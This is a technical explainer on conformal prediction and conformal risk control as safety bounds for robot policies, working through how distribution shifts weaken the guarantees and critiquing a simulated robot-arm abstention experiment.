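# Conformal Safety Bounds under Distribution Shift: What Happens When Noise, Tasks, Robots or Environments Change

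## What does a conformal safety bound promise, and on what condition?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for limiting how often a predictive model's output is wrong. The user picks a tolerable error rate, gathers labelled cases not used to train the model (the calibration data), and computes from them a cut-off on the model's scores that keeps errors on new cases below the chosen rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s. It works with any model, however poor, and any data distribution, provided that new cases come from the same process as the calibration data. A conformal safety bound uses this method to set an upper limit, computed from past data, on how often a system fails or acts unsafely. Many applications are in robotics, where surroundings, tasks and hardware all change. Any difference between the process that produced the calibration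 data and the one that produces new cases is a distribution shift, and it can make the limit invalid.

A robot arm that moves groceries might be driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before each movement, the robot can execute it or abstain, handing over to a fallback controller or a person. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that makes this choice for simulated arms. The policy generates several candidate movements, and a small, separately trained network gives the selected one a risk score, which is higher when the movement looks more likely to press too hard on an object. The robot executes the movement if the score is at or below a threshold and abstains otherwise.

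The threshold is hard to set because the risk score cannot be trusted as a probability, and nobody can observe at decision time whether the movement would be unsafe.

### The rank argument

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, sets a threshold by counting. Suppose the robot has a model that forecasts the peak contact force of a movement. Engineers run n movements that the model has never seen; these form the calibration set. For each one they compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the case fits the prediction. Here the actual force minus the forecast will do. They choose a target level α, the error rate they will tolerate, sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position

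k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score q. For a new movement, the predicted set contains every force up to the forecast plus q. With n = 375 and α = 0.05, k is 357.2 rounded up, so q is the 358th smallest score.

The guarantee is that coverage, the share of cases whose true outcome lies inside the predicted set, is at least 1−α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reproduces the short proof. Together, the new movement's score and the 375 old ones make 376 scores, and the proof assumes that no two are equal. The true force lies inside the predicted set exactly when the new score ranks among the lowest 358. *If the 376 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 376 ranks.*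 The chance that it ranks 358th or lower is therefore 358/376, or 95.2%. In general the chance is k/(n+1), which the choice of k makes at least 1−α and at most 1/(n+1) above it.

Only the italicised step uses exchangeability, and no step requires the forecasts to be good. If the robot executes only when the forecast plus q stays under the safe force, an unsafe execution requires the true force to fall outside the predicted set, which happens at most 5% of the time. This bound holds even with a bad model, but a bad model produces widely scattered scores and therefore a large q, so the robot hardly ever moves.

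Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if it has the same joint distribution as every permutation of itself, so the order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this definition, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though each draw affects the next.

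In robotics, the timesteps within one attempt at a task are not exchangeable, because each follows from the one before. Researchers therefore often treat the whole attempt, called a rollout, as one case and keep only its highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts per task at α = 0.05. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the alarm threshold is the largest of the 19 rollout maxima. With only 18 rollouts, k would still be 19, but there would be no nineteenth score, so the threshold would have to be infinite.

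### Conformal risk control

Forecasting force limits unsafe executions only indirectly. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalised the method to limit the expected value of almost any loss. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. For the grocery robot, we can set the loss to 1 if the robot executes an unsafe movement and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. Lowering the threshold can never raise this loss, so the second condition holds.

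The rule is to pick the least cautious setting at which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n+1) ≤ α,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on the calibration cases. The added B is the finite-sample correction. It enters the unseen case in the books at the worst possible loss.

To see why this works, suppose an engineer already knew the new case's loss and used all n+1 cases to choose a setting that keeps their average loss at or below α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss equals that average. The real engineer has to assume the worst about the new case, and so chooses a setting at least as cautious. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α. Exchangeability plays the same role as in the earlier argument, but the last step also requires monotonicity.

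Singh and colleagues use a marginally stricter form for their robot: the average loss on the calibration set must not exceed ε − 1/(n+1), where ε is their symbol for the target level. With 375 calibration decisions and ε = 0.05, the permitted average is 0.05 − 1/376 = 0.0473. Multiplied by 375 that gives 17.75, so the robot may commit at most 17 executed violations on the calibration set. A plain 5% of 375 would have allowed 18; the correction costs one violation. In practice the engineer ranks the unsafe calibration decisions by risk score and raises the threshold until it is just short of the eighteenth lowest. (The formula in *BOKBO* asks for the smallest threshold that meets the condition. Read literally, that robot would never move, so the formula must mean the largest.)

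The same rule limits how small ε can be. Even with no violations in the calibration record, the condition is 0 ≤ ε − 1/(n+1), so ε must be at least 1/(n+1). This minimum is 0.27% with 375 decisions and 1.3% with 75. A target of one unsafe execution in a thousand decisions needs at least 999 labelled calibration decisions, and with exactly 999, none can be an executed violation.

### The average and the one threshold that ships

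The 95% in the rank argument is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over both the new case and the draw of the calibration set. An engineer who installs a robot draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and keeps using it. The true error rate of that threshold may be above or below the target.

How far off it can be is known exactly. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration set yields (the result is Vovk's):

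coverage ~ Beta(n+1−l, l), with l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋,

where these brackets mean rounding down. For n = 375 and α = 0.05, l is 18. The realised error rate then has a mean of 18/376, about 4.8%, and a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. The chance that the threshold actually in use has a true error rate above 5% comes to about 40%. Since the grocery robot's threshold also sits at the eighteenth score in a ranking, the same figures describe its rate of unsafe executions, as long as the calibration set contains at least 18 unsafe decisions.

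More calibration data narrows the spread of coverage around the target, but the chance of missing the target stays close to one half. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, put the chance of exceeding the target risk at 48% for n = 500 and α = 0.1. With 1,000 cases and the same α, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which many users could accept. The shortfall can be larger with very small calibration sets. If the threshold is the largest of the maxima from 19 independent rollouts, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%, because this happens whenever all 19 maxima fall in the lower 90% of the distribution.

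An engineer who wants assurance about the one deployed threshold can instead require that the error rate stay below α with a stated probability over the calibration draw. The robot then executes less often. For the robot with 375 calibration decisions, the Beta distribution shows that 90% confidence in an error rate of 5% or less requires a limit of 12 executed violations on the calibration set instead of 17.

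### Pooled rates and single groups

The marginal guarantee also averages over kinds of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Prediction sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B still have 90% coverage. Similarly, if a robot performs ten tasks equally often, nine without any violation and the tenth with a violation half the time, its pooled violation rate is 5%, but a person standing next to it during the tenth task faces a 50% chance of a violation. Separate thresholds for each task can fix this where there is enough data, though a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general.

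A limit on the failure probability in each case also doesn't rule out clusters of failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, illustrate this with a collision warning system. Few drivers will ever meet more than one dangerous situation of the relevant kind, so they care about a low failure probability per situation. The operator of a large fleet has to worry about many warnings failing together, which the conformal guarantee permits.

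### False alarms and missed failures

For many robot monitors, the conformal guarantee limits only false alarms, because the monitors are calibrated on successful rollouts. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLA policies, computes a time-varying threshold from such rollouts. By the rank argument, the score of a new successful rollout never crosses that threshold with probability at least 1−α. The guarantee does not cover failing rollouts, which are not exchangeable with successful ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still satisfy it.

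*SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" 1−α, which could be misread as the probability that the alarm is correct. Suppose 1,000 rollouts include 100 failures, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches half of them. It raises 45 false alarms and 50 true ones, so nearly half of its alarms are wrong and it misses half of the failures, yet the guarantee still holds. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits false alarms because frequent ones make a monitor impractical. It notes that guaranteed detection would need either failure data for calibration or assumptions about what unfamiliar situations look like.

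Luo and colleagues calibrate on unsafe cases alone, so the rank argument applies to a new unsafe case, and the system warns in at least a fraction 1−ε of the situations that call for a warning. This takes about 1/ε unsafe examples, or about twenty for a 5% miss rate. A system that always warns would meet this bound trivially, and the quality of the score determines how many false alarms there are. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports a later quadcopter experiment that fitted a warning system to 25 unsafe trajectories at a time and repeated this 20 times. The miss rate stayed within its limit on 500 test trajectories, and adding safe trajectories to the fit reduced the false alarms.

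Limiting both errors at once is harder, because a threshold that meets both targets may not exist. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a framework called Learn then Test, which tests each candidate threshold as a hypothesis and keeps only those with strong enough evidence in the calibration data that they meet both targets. The guarantee covers false alarms and failures not caught in time, and it holds with a chosen probability over the draw of calibration data. Without a shift, both targets held in every run the procedure certified, compared with 57–71% of runs for the comparison detectors.

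### "Executed and unsafe" is not "unsafe when executed"

The loss that the grocery robot controls is 1 when a movement is both executed and unsafe, and its average runs over all decisions, abstentions included. This is a joint rate. The person beside the arm is more likely to care about the violation rate, the share of *executed* movements that are unsafe. Elementary probability connects them:

P(unsafe, given executed) = P(executed and unsafe) / P(executed).

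The denominator is the execution rate, the share of decisions on which the robot acts. Singh and colleagues report a median execution rate of 0.78 at ε = 0.05. At that rate, a joint rate of 0.05 permits a violation rate of 0.05/0.78, or about 6.4%, among executed movements. The gap widens as the robot acts less often. At an execution rate of 0.25, the permitted violation rate is 20%, and at 0.05, every executed movement could be unsafe without breaking the bound.

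The main theorem in *BOKBO* nevertheless applies the limit ε to the violation rate among executed decisions, which is a conditional rate. Its proof uses the standard risk-control argument, which limits the joint rate, meaning the share of all decisions that are both executed and in violation. The theorem as stated therefore does not follow from the rule.

The bound can hold without making any executed movement safer, as happens when the risk score is worthless. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, 8.6% of movements were unsafe when the robot always acted. If a random number replaces the risk score and the rule is applied with 375 calibration decisions, the robot abstains at random on a little under half of its decisions. The joint rate falls to about 4.8%, which satisfies the bound, but 8.6% of the movements the robot executes are still unsafe.

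There is no easy fix, because the violation rate among executed decisions is not monotone in the threshold. Raising the threshold may admit safe movements and lower the rate, or admit unsafe ones and raise it. The last step of the risk-control proof then fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a non-monotone loss for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that if the threshold is chosen from a fixed list of m candidates using n calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most order √(log m / n). For 100 candidates and 1,000 calibration cases, their limit on the excess is 0.056, which is more than the 5% target itself.

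Another approach in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, roughly meaning that one additional case barely affects the chosen setting. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, work on the ratio directly and also certify a minimum execution rate. The minimum is useful because a small denominator makes the ratio hard to estimate precisely, and a robot that almost never acts is of little use. Learn then Test can also handle the conditional rate. Engineers can therefore get a guarantee on executed movements, but it requires a different calculation from the one that allowed 17 violations.

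### What can shift

Every guarantee above requires the new case to resemble the calibration cases, and several kinds of change can break that resemblance. The inputs can change while their relation to the outcome stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a vision system whose engineers collect calibration images in the morning and run it in the afternoon, in different light. The mix of tasks can change, so that a heavy bottle that appeared in a tenth of the calibration cases appears in half of the day's work. The relation of input to outcome can change while the images stay identical, as when the gripper pads wear smooth. The policy can also change, since a software update alters the movements and often the scores. For this reason, *SAFECAST* (2026), which presents another failure detector for VLA policies, freezes the policy before training the detector and keeps it fixed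 through calibration and evaluation. The robot's body can change too, and a stiffer arm turns the same command into a different force. The effect of any of these changes depends on the scores. The proofs require exchangeable pairs of score and outcome, not exchangeable camera images, so new lighting that leaves the distribution of those pairs unchanged does not affect the guarantee. But a barely visible change that moves the scores of unsafe movements below the threshold can use up the whole allowance.

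## How much of the promise can a shift take away?

Once an engineer has computed a threshold q and installed it, a shift can change the scores but not q. Coverage after the shift is the share of new scores at or below the old threshold:

coverage after the shift = F_new(q),

where F_new(x) is the probability that a score from the new process is at most x. If F_old is the same function for the calibration process, the loss of coverage is F_old(q) − F_new(q). This is a net flow across the threshold: the share of cases whose scores have risen past q, minus the share whose scores have dropped below it.

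A shift that moves no scores across the threshold q leaves coverage unchanged. Repainting the wall behind the grocery robot changes every camera image, but coverage stays at 95% if the force forecasts are off by the same amounts as before. If worn gripper pads make the arm squeeze one newton harder and the forecast doesn't account for it, and 6% of the calibration scores lay within one newton below q, coverage falls to 89%.

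A shift can also raise coverage above the target. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give the example of outcomes that become less variable over time. They add that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage. A rise is safe but wasteful, because the robot abstains more often than it needs to.

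### A worked example

Let the score be the absolute error of a forecast, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then 95% of scores lie below 1.96, so with plenty of calibration data q is about 1.96. Now the standard deviation rises to s. A new score stays below q when a standard normal variable lies within ±1.96/s, so

coverage after the shift = 2Φ(1.96/s) − 1,

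where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the spread grows by 25%, coverage falls from 95% to about 88%. Growth of 50% brings it to 81%, and a doubling to 67%. Even the mildest of these changes more than doubles the error rate, from 5% to 11.7%.

Coverage on real data can be as sensitive to shift. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) fitted models to nine standard regression datasets and calibrated them for 95% coverage. They then gave more weight to test cases whose inputs lay towards one end of the main direction of variation, without changing the relation between input and outcome. Over 50 random splits of each dataset, coverage often fell short even under small reweightings, sometimes by a wide margin. Barber and colleagues tested a geographical shift. They used data from 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how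 the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 other counties. Standard conformal prediction around a least-squares model achieved 74% coverage against a target of 90%.

### The total variation bound

Nobody knows F_new before deployment, so theorists ask how low coverage can go when the new process lies within a given distance of the old one. The simplest distance is total variation, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

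The bound takes two lines to derive. "The score is at most q" is an event, so its probability under the two processes differs by at most d:

F_new(q) ≥ F_old(q) − d.

This holds for every value of q that the calibration data might produce. Averaged over calibration sets, F_old(q) is at least 1−α by the rank argument, so

coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − d.

The table applies this to the normal example.

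| Standard deviation after the shift | Actual coverage | Total variation distance | Lowest coverage the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 88.3% | 0.108 | 84.2% |
| 1.5 | 80.9% | 0.194 | 75.6% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 0.323 | 62.7% |

The bound is too pessimistic here because total variation measures the difference between the two distributions on the event where they differ most, and that event need not involve the threshold. For s = 1.25, the event is "the score is below 1.11", whose probability falls 10.7 points after the shift, from 73.4% to 62.7%. The probability that the score is below the actual threshold of 1.96 falls by only 6.7 points.

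How much of the guarantee is lost depends on which distributions the engineer compares. With the repainted wall, the total variation distance between old and new images is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the distance between old and new scores is zero. Processing data can never increase total variation, so using the score distance always gives a bound at least as strong as using the image distance, and often a much stronger one.

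The bound also applies to conformal risk control for the grocery robot, because "executed and unsafe" is an event too. Here, d is the distance between the old and new joint distributions of the risk score and the safe-or-unsafe outcome. With a target of 5% and d = 0.05, up to 10% of all movements can be both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 78% of movements, up to 12.8% of the executed ones can be unsafe, compared with 6.4% without a shift.

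### When the calibration data are themselves mixed

So far we have assumed that every calibration case comes from one process and that the new case is independent of them all. In practice, engineers often pool data from several weeks in which conditions changed, or one case may influence the next. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that holds however the cases depend on each other.

Their idea is to measure how much a swap would matter. Take the list of n+1 scores, with the new one last, and exchange the new score with the i-th calibration score. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole list before the swap and its distribution afterwards. Exchangeable data have dᵢ = 0 for every i. In general,

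coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n+1).

The proof changes only the step of the rank argument that needed exchangeability. A score is "strange" if it is among the largest α(n+1) scores in the full list, with that number rounded down. Coverage fails only when the new score is strange. Under exchangeability, the new score is as likely to be strange as any other. Without it, the new score's chance of being strange exceeds the i-th score's chance by at most dᵢ, because swapping the two scores changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. Averaged over all positions in the list, the chance of being strange is at most α, because at most a share α of the scores can be strange at once. The dᵢ average to the sum in the formula, so the chance that coverage fails is at most α plus that sum.

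A sequence can be far from exchangeable and still have small swap distances. In one of Barber and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 with probability 0.5 + η on even-numbered cases and 0.5 − η on odd-numbered ones. This alternation is easy to detect over a long run, so the whole sequence is almost as far as possible from any exchangeable one. But swapping two cases hardly changes the distribution, so the theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − 4η.

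The more general bound can be looser when the cases are independent. A swap changes two places in the list, so the distance dᵢ can be as large as 2d − d², nearly twice the distance d between the two processes. In the normal example with s = 1.25, this lowers the guaranteed coverage to about 75%, compared with 84% from the direct argument. The direct bound is therefore better when the data switch abruptly from a single calibration process to a single new one.

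Barber and colleagues also let the engineer give each calibration case a weight, fixed in advance, so that cases thought to resemble the new one count more. The bound then uses the weighted average of the swap distances. Setting all the weights to zero removes the loss, but the predicted set then contains every possible outcome.

### Why the bound says little about rare failures

The total variation bound adds the distance d to the permitted error rate, whatever that rate was. A distance of 0.05 raises a permitted rate of 5% to 10%, 1% to 6%, and 0.1% to 5.1%, which is 51 times the original rate.

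If only the distance is known, this bound cannot be improved. If 5% of the cases, all of them successes, are replaced with failures, the distance is 0.05 and the error rate rises by the full five points. Most shifts do less damage because only part of the change turns successes into failures. In the normal example, a target of 0.1% gives a threshold of 3.29. When the spread grows by 25%, the error rate rises to 0.85%, while the bound allows 10.9%. The bound is more than ten times the actual rate, but the increase is still serious. The same shift multiplied a 5% error rate by 2.3, but it multiplies a 0.1% rate by 8.5 because a change in spread has a larger proportional effect farther out in the tail.

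A stricter assumption gives a bound that multiplies the error rate, which is more useful for rare failures. Suppose 5% of a robot's calibration cases came from a loading bay where it will no longer work, and the rest match its future work exactly. The error rate over the calibration process is 0.95 times the future rate plus 0.05 times the loading-bay rate. This is at most α, so the future rate is at most α/0.95. A 5% allowance becomes 5.3%, and a 0.1% allowance becomes 0.105%. More generally, Barber and colleagues prove that for independent cases, if a share c of the calibration process is contamination and the rest matches deployment, the error rate in deployment is at most α/(1−c).

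The multiplicative bound works when deployment drops something that calibration included, but safety engineers worry more about things that calibration left out. If the loading bay is missing from the calibration data and supplies 5% of the future work, every case there might fail, and the overall error rate could approach 10%. No multiplicative bound applies, because cases that had zero probability in calibration can now occur. The wider normal distribution fails the condition too. Very large scores become more likely by a factor that grows without limit, so the calibration process cannot contain the new one as a fixed share.

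### Raising the threshold in advance

An engineer who expects a shift can use robust conformal prediction to choose a more cautious threshold from the start. They first specify a set of distributions that the new scores might follow, usually a "ball" of all distributions within a chosen radius of the calibration distribution. They then calculate, for each possible threshold, the lowest coverage that any distribution in the set would give, and choose the smallest threshold whose worst-case coverage is at least 1−α.

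Within a total variation ball of radius ρ, coverage can fall by up to ρ, so the engineer aims for 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α. With 375 calibration cases, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.03, the threshold moves from the 358th smallest score to the 369th. Once ρ reaches α (0.05 in this example), the required level is 100% and no finite threshold is guaranteed to be enough, however much calibration data there is.

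**Balls of reweighted distributions.** Cauchois and colleagues use f-divergences, which compare the new and old probability of each score by their ratio. The divergence is the average of f(new probability / old probability) under the old distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = ½(t−1)² gives a version of the chi-square divergence and leads to a simple formula.

Suppose a threshold has coverage β under the old distribution. The cheapest way to reduce coverage to z is to scale every probability below the threshold by one common factor and every probability above it by another. The problem then reduces to comparing two biased coins, one with probability β and one with probability z. Their divergence is (z−β)² / (2β(1−β)). Setting this equal to the radius r and solving for z gives

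worst coverage = β − √(2rβ(1−β)).

(*Robust Validation* prints this formula next to f(t) = (t−1)², but it belongs to the version with the factor ½.)

For r = 0.01, a threshold with 95% coverage before the shift still has at least 91.9% coverage after it. To keep 95% in the worst case, the engineer must set β to 97.3%, which raises the threshold in the normal example from 1.96 to 2.21. Cauchois and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually if the chosen radius was too small. With ample calibration data, a threshold set for r = 0.01 still gives at least 92.7% coverage when the true divergence is 0.04.

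This ball gives a tighter bound on rare failures than total variation does, because the possible increase in the error rate shrinks with the square root of the target. For a target of 0.1% and r = 0.01, the error rate can rise to about 0.55%. The ball also contains shifts with a total variation distance of 0.07, for which the additive bound would allow an error rate of 7.2%.

The chi-square ball can only reweight scores that the calibration process could already produce, and it penalises large density ratios heavily. If a new fault creates scores that were impossible before, the divergence is infinite and no radius covers the shift. In the normal example, the divergence also becomes infinite once the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, so the second and third rows of the table above lie outside every ball.

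**Balls with a local and a global radius.** *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows two kinds of change at once. Every score may move by up to a local radius δ, and a share of cases up to the global radius ρ may take any score. For the grocery robot, δ could stand for slightly worn pads that add a little force to every grip, and ρ for the occasional object unlike anything in the calibration set. Setting δ = 0 gives the total variation ball, and setting ρ = 0 means no score can move by more than δ.

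The worst case applies both changes in the harmful direction. It raises all scores by δ and then lifts a share ρ of them from below the threshold to above it. Coverage at a threshold q falls to

F_old(q − δ) − ρ,

and the robust threshold is the old score at level 1 − α + ρ, plus δ. As before, ρ has to be smaller than α, while δ can take any value at the price of a higher threshold.

This comparison of the three balls uses the mildest shift in the normal example, where the spread grows by 25%. Each radius below is just large enough for the ball to contain the shifted distribution. The figures hold if the engineer knows the old distribution exactly.

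| Allowed shifts | Radius | Guaranteed coverage at 1.96 | Threshold that guarantees 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.108 | 84.2% | none |
| Chi-square | 0.105 | 85.0% | 2.64 |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | δ = 0.3, ρ = 0.022 | 88.1% | 2.50 |
| This shift alone | – | 88.3% | 2.45 |

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball comes close to the ideal threshold because a wider spread mostly moves each score a short distance, which is the kind of change δ describes. Total variation treats short and long moves the same. However, the comparison favors the method because δ = 0.3 was easy to choose once the answer was known. A different δ would have needed a different ρ, and at δ = 0 the advantage disappears.

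A higher threshold also has a cost, because the grocery robot then refuses more movements, including on days when nothing has shifted.

### Choosing the radius

Each of these guarantees gives a minimum coverage provided the shift stays within a stated size, but calibration data cannot establish that it will. Suppose two factories give an engineer identical calibration sets. The robot's future work matches the data in the first factory, while the second is about to replace every object on the line. Any rule that computes a radius from the calibration set gives the same radius for both factories, and the second factory's shift could be larger than any finite radius the rule produces. Barber and colleagues state the general limit that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case bears no resemblance to the old data.

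Setting the radius to zero is also an assumption, often a poor one, that the distribution will not shift. Cauchois and colleagues cite Benjamin Recht and others, who tried to reproduce the test sets of two standard image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures. On the new test sets, the accuracy of published models still fell by 3–15% for one benchmark and by more than 11% for the other.

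Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of radius a "fundamental challenge" and offer a heuristic. They assume that future data will differ from the calibration set about as much as parts of that set differ from one another. Their procedure slices the inputs along many randomly chosen directions and finds the slice with the worst coverage in each direction, ignoring slices with too few cases. It then picks a radius large enough to restore the target coverage in the worst slice for most directions. A variant that needs less computation uses regression to find the direction in which the scores rise fastest and slices only along it.

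This is a sensible way to prepare for a different mix of familiar conditions. If the robot already does badly with heavy objects, the procedure can find those cases and protect against a day with more of them. If only the inputs shift and their new frequencies are known, reweighting the calibration cases by the likelihood ratio is more precise. The procedure cannot find the effect of worn gripper pads if every calibration case used new ones. The resulting radius does protect against any shift in the scores up to that size, whatever its cause, but the calibration data don't show how much force the wear will add.

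Knowledge from outside the calibration set can help set ρ and δ. In tests on two image datasets, Aolaritei and colleagues created the shift themselves by adding noise to every pixel and corrupting up to 5% of the labels. They set ρ to the share of corrupted labels. In theory, δ can be set by multiplying the pixel noise by the steepest rate at which the score can change. That rate proved far too cautious, so they multiplied by 2 instead, which worked in all their tests. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the corruption grew, while the robust thresholds kept coverage at or above the 90% target.

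The third dataset that Aolaritei and colleagues tested, photographs from wildlife cameras, contained a natural shift to new camera locations, and nobody knew the right radii for it. They tried a grid of values and measured coverage on the shifted photographs. Some pairs of radii reached 90% coverage with predicted sets of about 7 species out of 182. Finding those pairs required labelled photographs from the new locations, and an engineer who has enough of those can simply recalibrate. They leave estimating the radii automatically to future work.

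The same problem arises in applications. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses robust thresholds to plan a vehicle's path among moving obstacles. The method also needs a limit on the remaining mismatch between its calibration data and the real environment. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) describes a safety filter for the throttle of a simulated F-16. One line of its calibration procedure sets the threshold "robustly inflated if desired", but the paper gives no radius. An inflated threshold is more cautious, but without a radius nobody can tell which shifts it covers.

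The engineer can also fix the threshold first and then find the largest radius at which worst-case coverage still meets the target. If the grocery robot can abstain as often as it would with a threshold at the 369th of its 375 scores, the 95% promise holds under any shift with a total variation distance of up to 0.03. With a threshold at the 358th score, it holds only up to a distance of 0.002.

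## Does the bound survive moderate changes within a benchmark?

The formulas above limit how much a shift could weaken the safety guarantee, but only an experiment can show how much an ordinary shift does weaken it. In theirs, Singh and colleagues calibrated a simulated arm's abstention rule under one set of conditions, then changed the policy's temperature, the objects or the set of tasks, and counted unsafe movements. They conclude that the bound, at a target of 5%, holds under four shifts within a task suite. Their figures are encouraging but support a weaker conclusion.

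### The experiment

The arm works in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 manipulation tasks in five suites, according to Hugging Face's *LIBERO* documentation. Singh and colleagues use an "object" suite of ten pick-and-place tasks, each with a different grocery item, and a "spatial" suite of ten tasks that require spatial reasoning. The policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO.

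At each decision, the policy proposes a short sequence of movements. The system makes eight candidates by adding random noise to this sequence at one of five strengths, and a scoring function picks one. Earlier systems of this kind always execute the chosen candidate, even if all eight are unsafe, whereas BOKBO can abstain.

The violation predictor, which supplies the risk score, has about 128,000 parameters. Its inputs include features from two camera images, the state of the arm, the candidate movement, the policy's original proposal and a task label. Singh and colleagues also tried two scores that need no training: the policy's confidence in the chosen candidate, and the disagreement among the eight candidates. Both scores measured how much noise the system had added. Their rank correlation was 0.98 with noise strength and close to zero with violations. The learned predictor's correlation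 with violations was 0.38 in absolute value.

Whether a movement counts as unsafe depends almost entirely on contact force. Each task has its own limit, because a single limit of 50 newtons would have classified 92% of the expert demonstrations with butter as unsafe. Singh and colleagues replayed 50 expert demonstrations per task in the simulator, took the 99th percentile of the peak forces and added 10 newtons, with a minimum limit of 50 newtons. The limits range from 50 newtons for cream cheese to 260 for butter. "Unsafe" therefore means rougher than an expert handling the same object, and less force might still damage a real carton or injure a nearby hand.

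With these limits, the violation rate without abstention fell from 45% to 8.6%. However, the ten per-object rates behind the 8.6% average only 4.9%. If the objects are equally common, the arm would meet a 5% target without abstaining. The study doesn't give the weights that would explain the difference.

For each evaluation, Singh and colleagues divided the recorded decisions at random into three parts. They trained the predictor on one part, set the threshold on another and measured violations on the last. They did this 100 times for each of five training seeds. The resulting 500 evaluations are not independent, because they all reshuffle the same pool of decisions.

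The largest runs had 1,250 decisions, with 375 used for calibration and 375 for testing. But the shift results use the same unshifted baseline as the runs with 250 decisions. If those runs were split in the same proportions, they had 75 calibration and 75 test decisions, and the calibration rule would permit only two executed violations among the 75 calibration decisions.

### What the shifts did

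The results at ε = 0.05 are below. "Bound held" is the share of splits in which the measured violation rate among executed movements was within the target.

| Test condition | Median violation rate | Bound held | Median execution rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted object suite | 2.7% | 86% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Higher policy temperature | 4.1% | 81% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Held-out objects | 3.8% | 78% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
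| Object suite to spatial suite | 4.4% | 79% | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Singh and colleagues count the bound as holding when the median across splits is below 5%. By that standard, a bound could fail in almost half of all splits and still pass. Here it failed in 14% of splits without a shift and in 19–22% with one.

The count of four shifts is also generous. Four conditions passed, but one of them is the unshifted baseline and another is the move to a different suite, so only two are shifts within a suite. (A further test, with more action noise than the calibration data contained, broke the bound.)

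Some of the failures come from small test sets. With 75 test decisions and an execution rate of 0.78, the arm executes about 58 movements. Two violations among 58 is 3.4% and three is 5.2%, so a single violation can decide whether the bound held. Even at ε = 0.10, a target the arm meets on average without abstaining, the bound held in only 87% of splits. The drop under shift is probably real, though, because it is five to eight percentage points, while the share of splits in which the bound held had a standard deviation of only 2.4 points between training seeds.

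The arm executed fewer movements under all three shifts. The predictor evidently gave higher risk scores to unfamiliar conditions, and the fixed threshold turned those scores into abstentions. If an abstention rule has to fail, it should fail by abstaining too often, but the arm then gets less done. Task success fell by four to nine points. This measure is hard to interpret, because without a shift it rose from 0.68 to 0.70 when the arm was allowed to abstain. Abstaining cannot complete a task, so either the measure excludes abstentions or the fallback sometimes succeeds.

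The effect of changing suites appears smaller when the baseline is calibration on the spatial suite itself. With that calibration, Singh and colleagues found a median violation rate of 3.4%, and the bound held in 83% of splits. So only about 1.0 point of the 1.7-point rise in the table comes from using the other suite's calibration.

For the held-out objects test, five randomly chosen items were used for calibration and the other five for testing. Milk, ketchup and tomato sauce cause most of the violations in this suite, so the result depends on which of those three were in each group.

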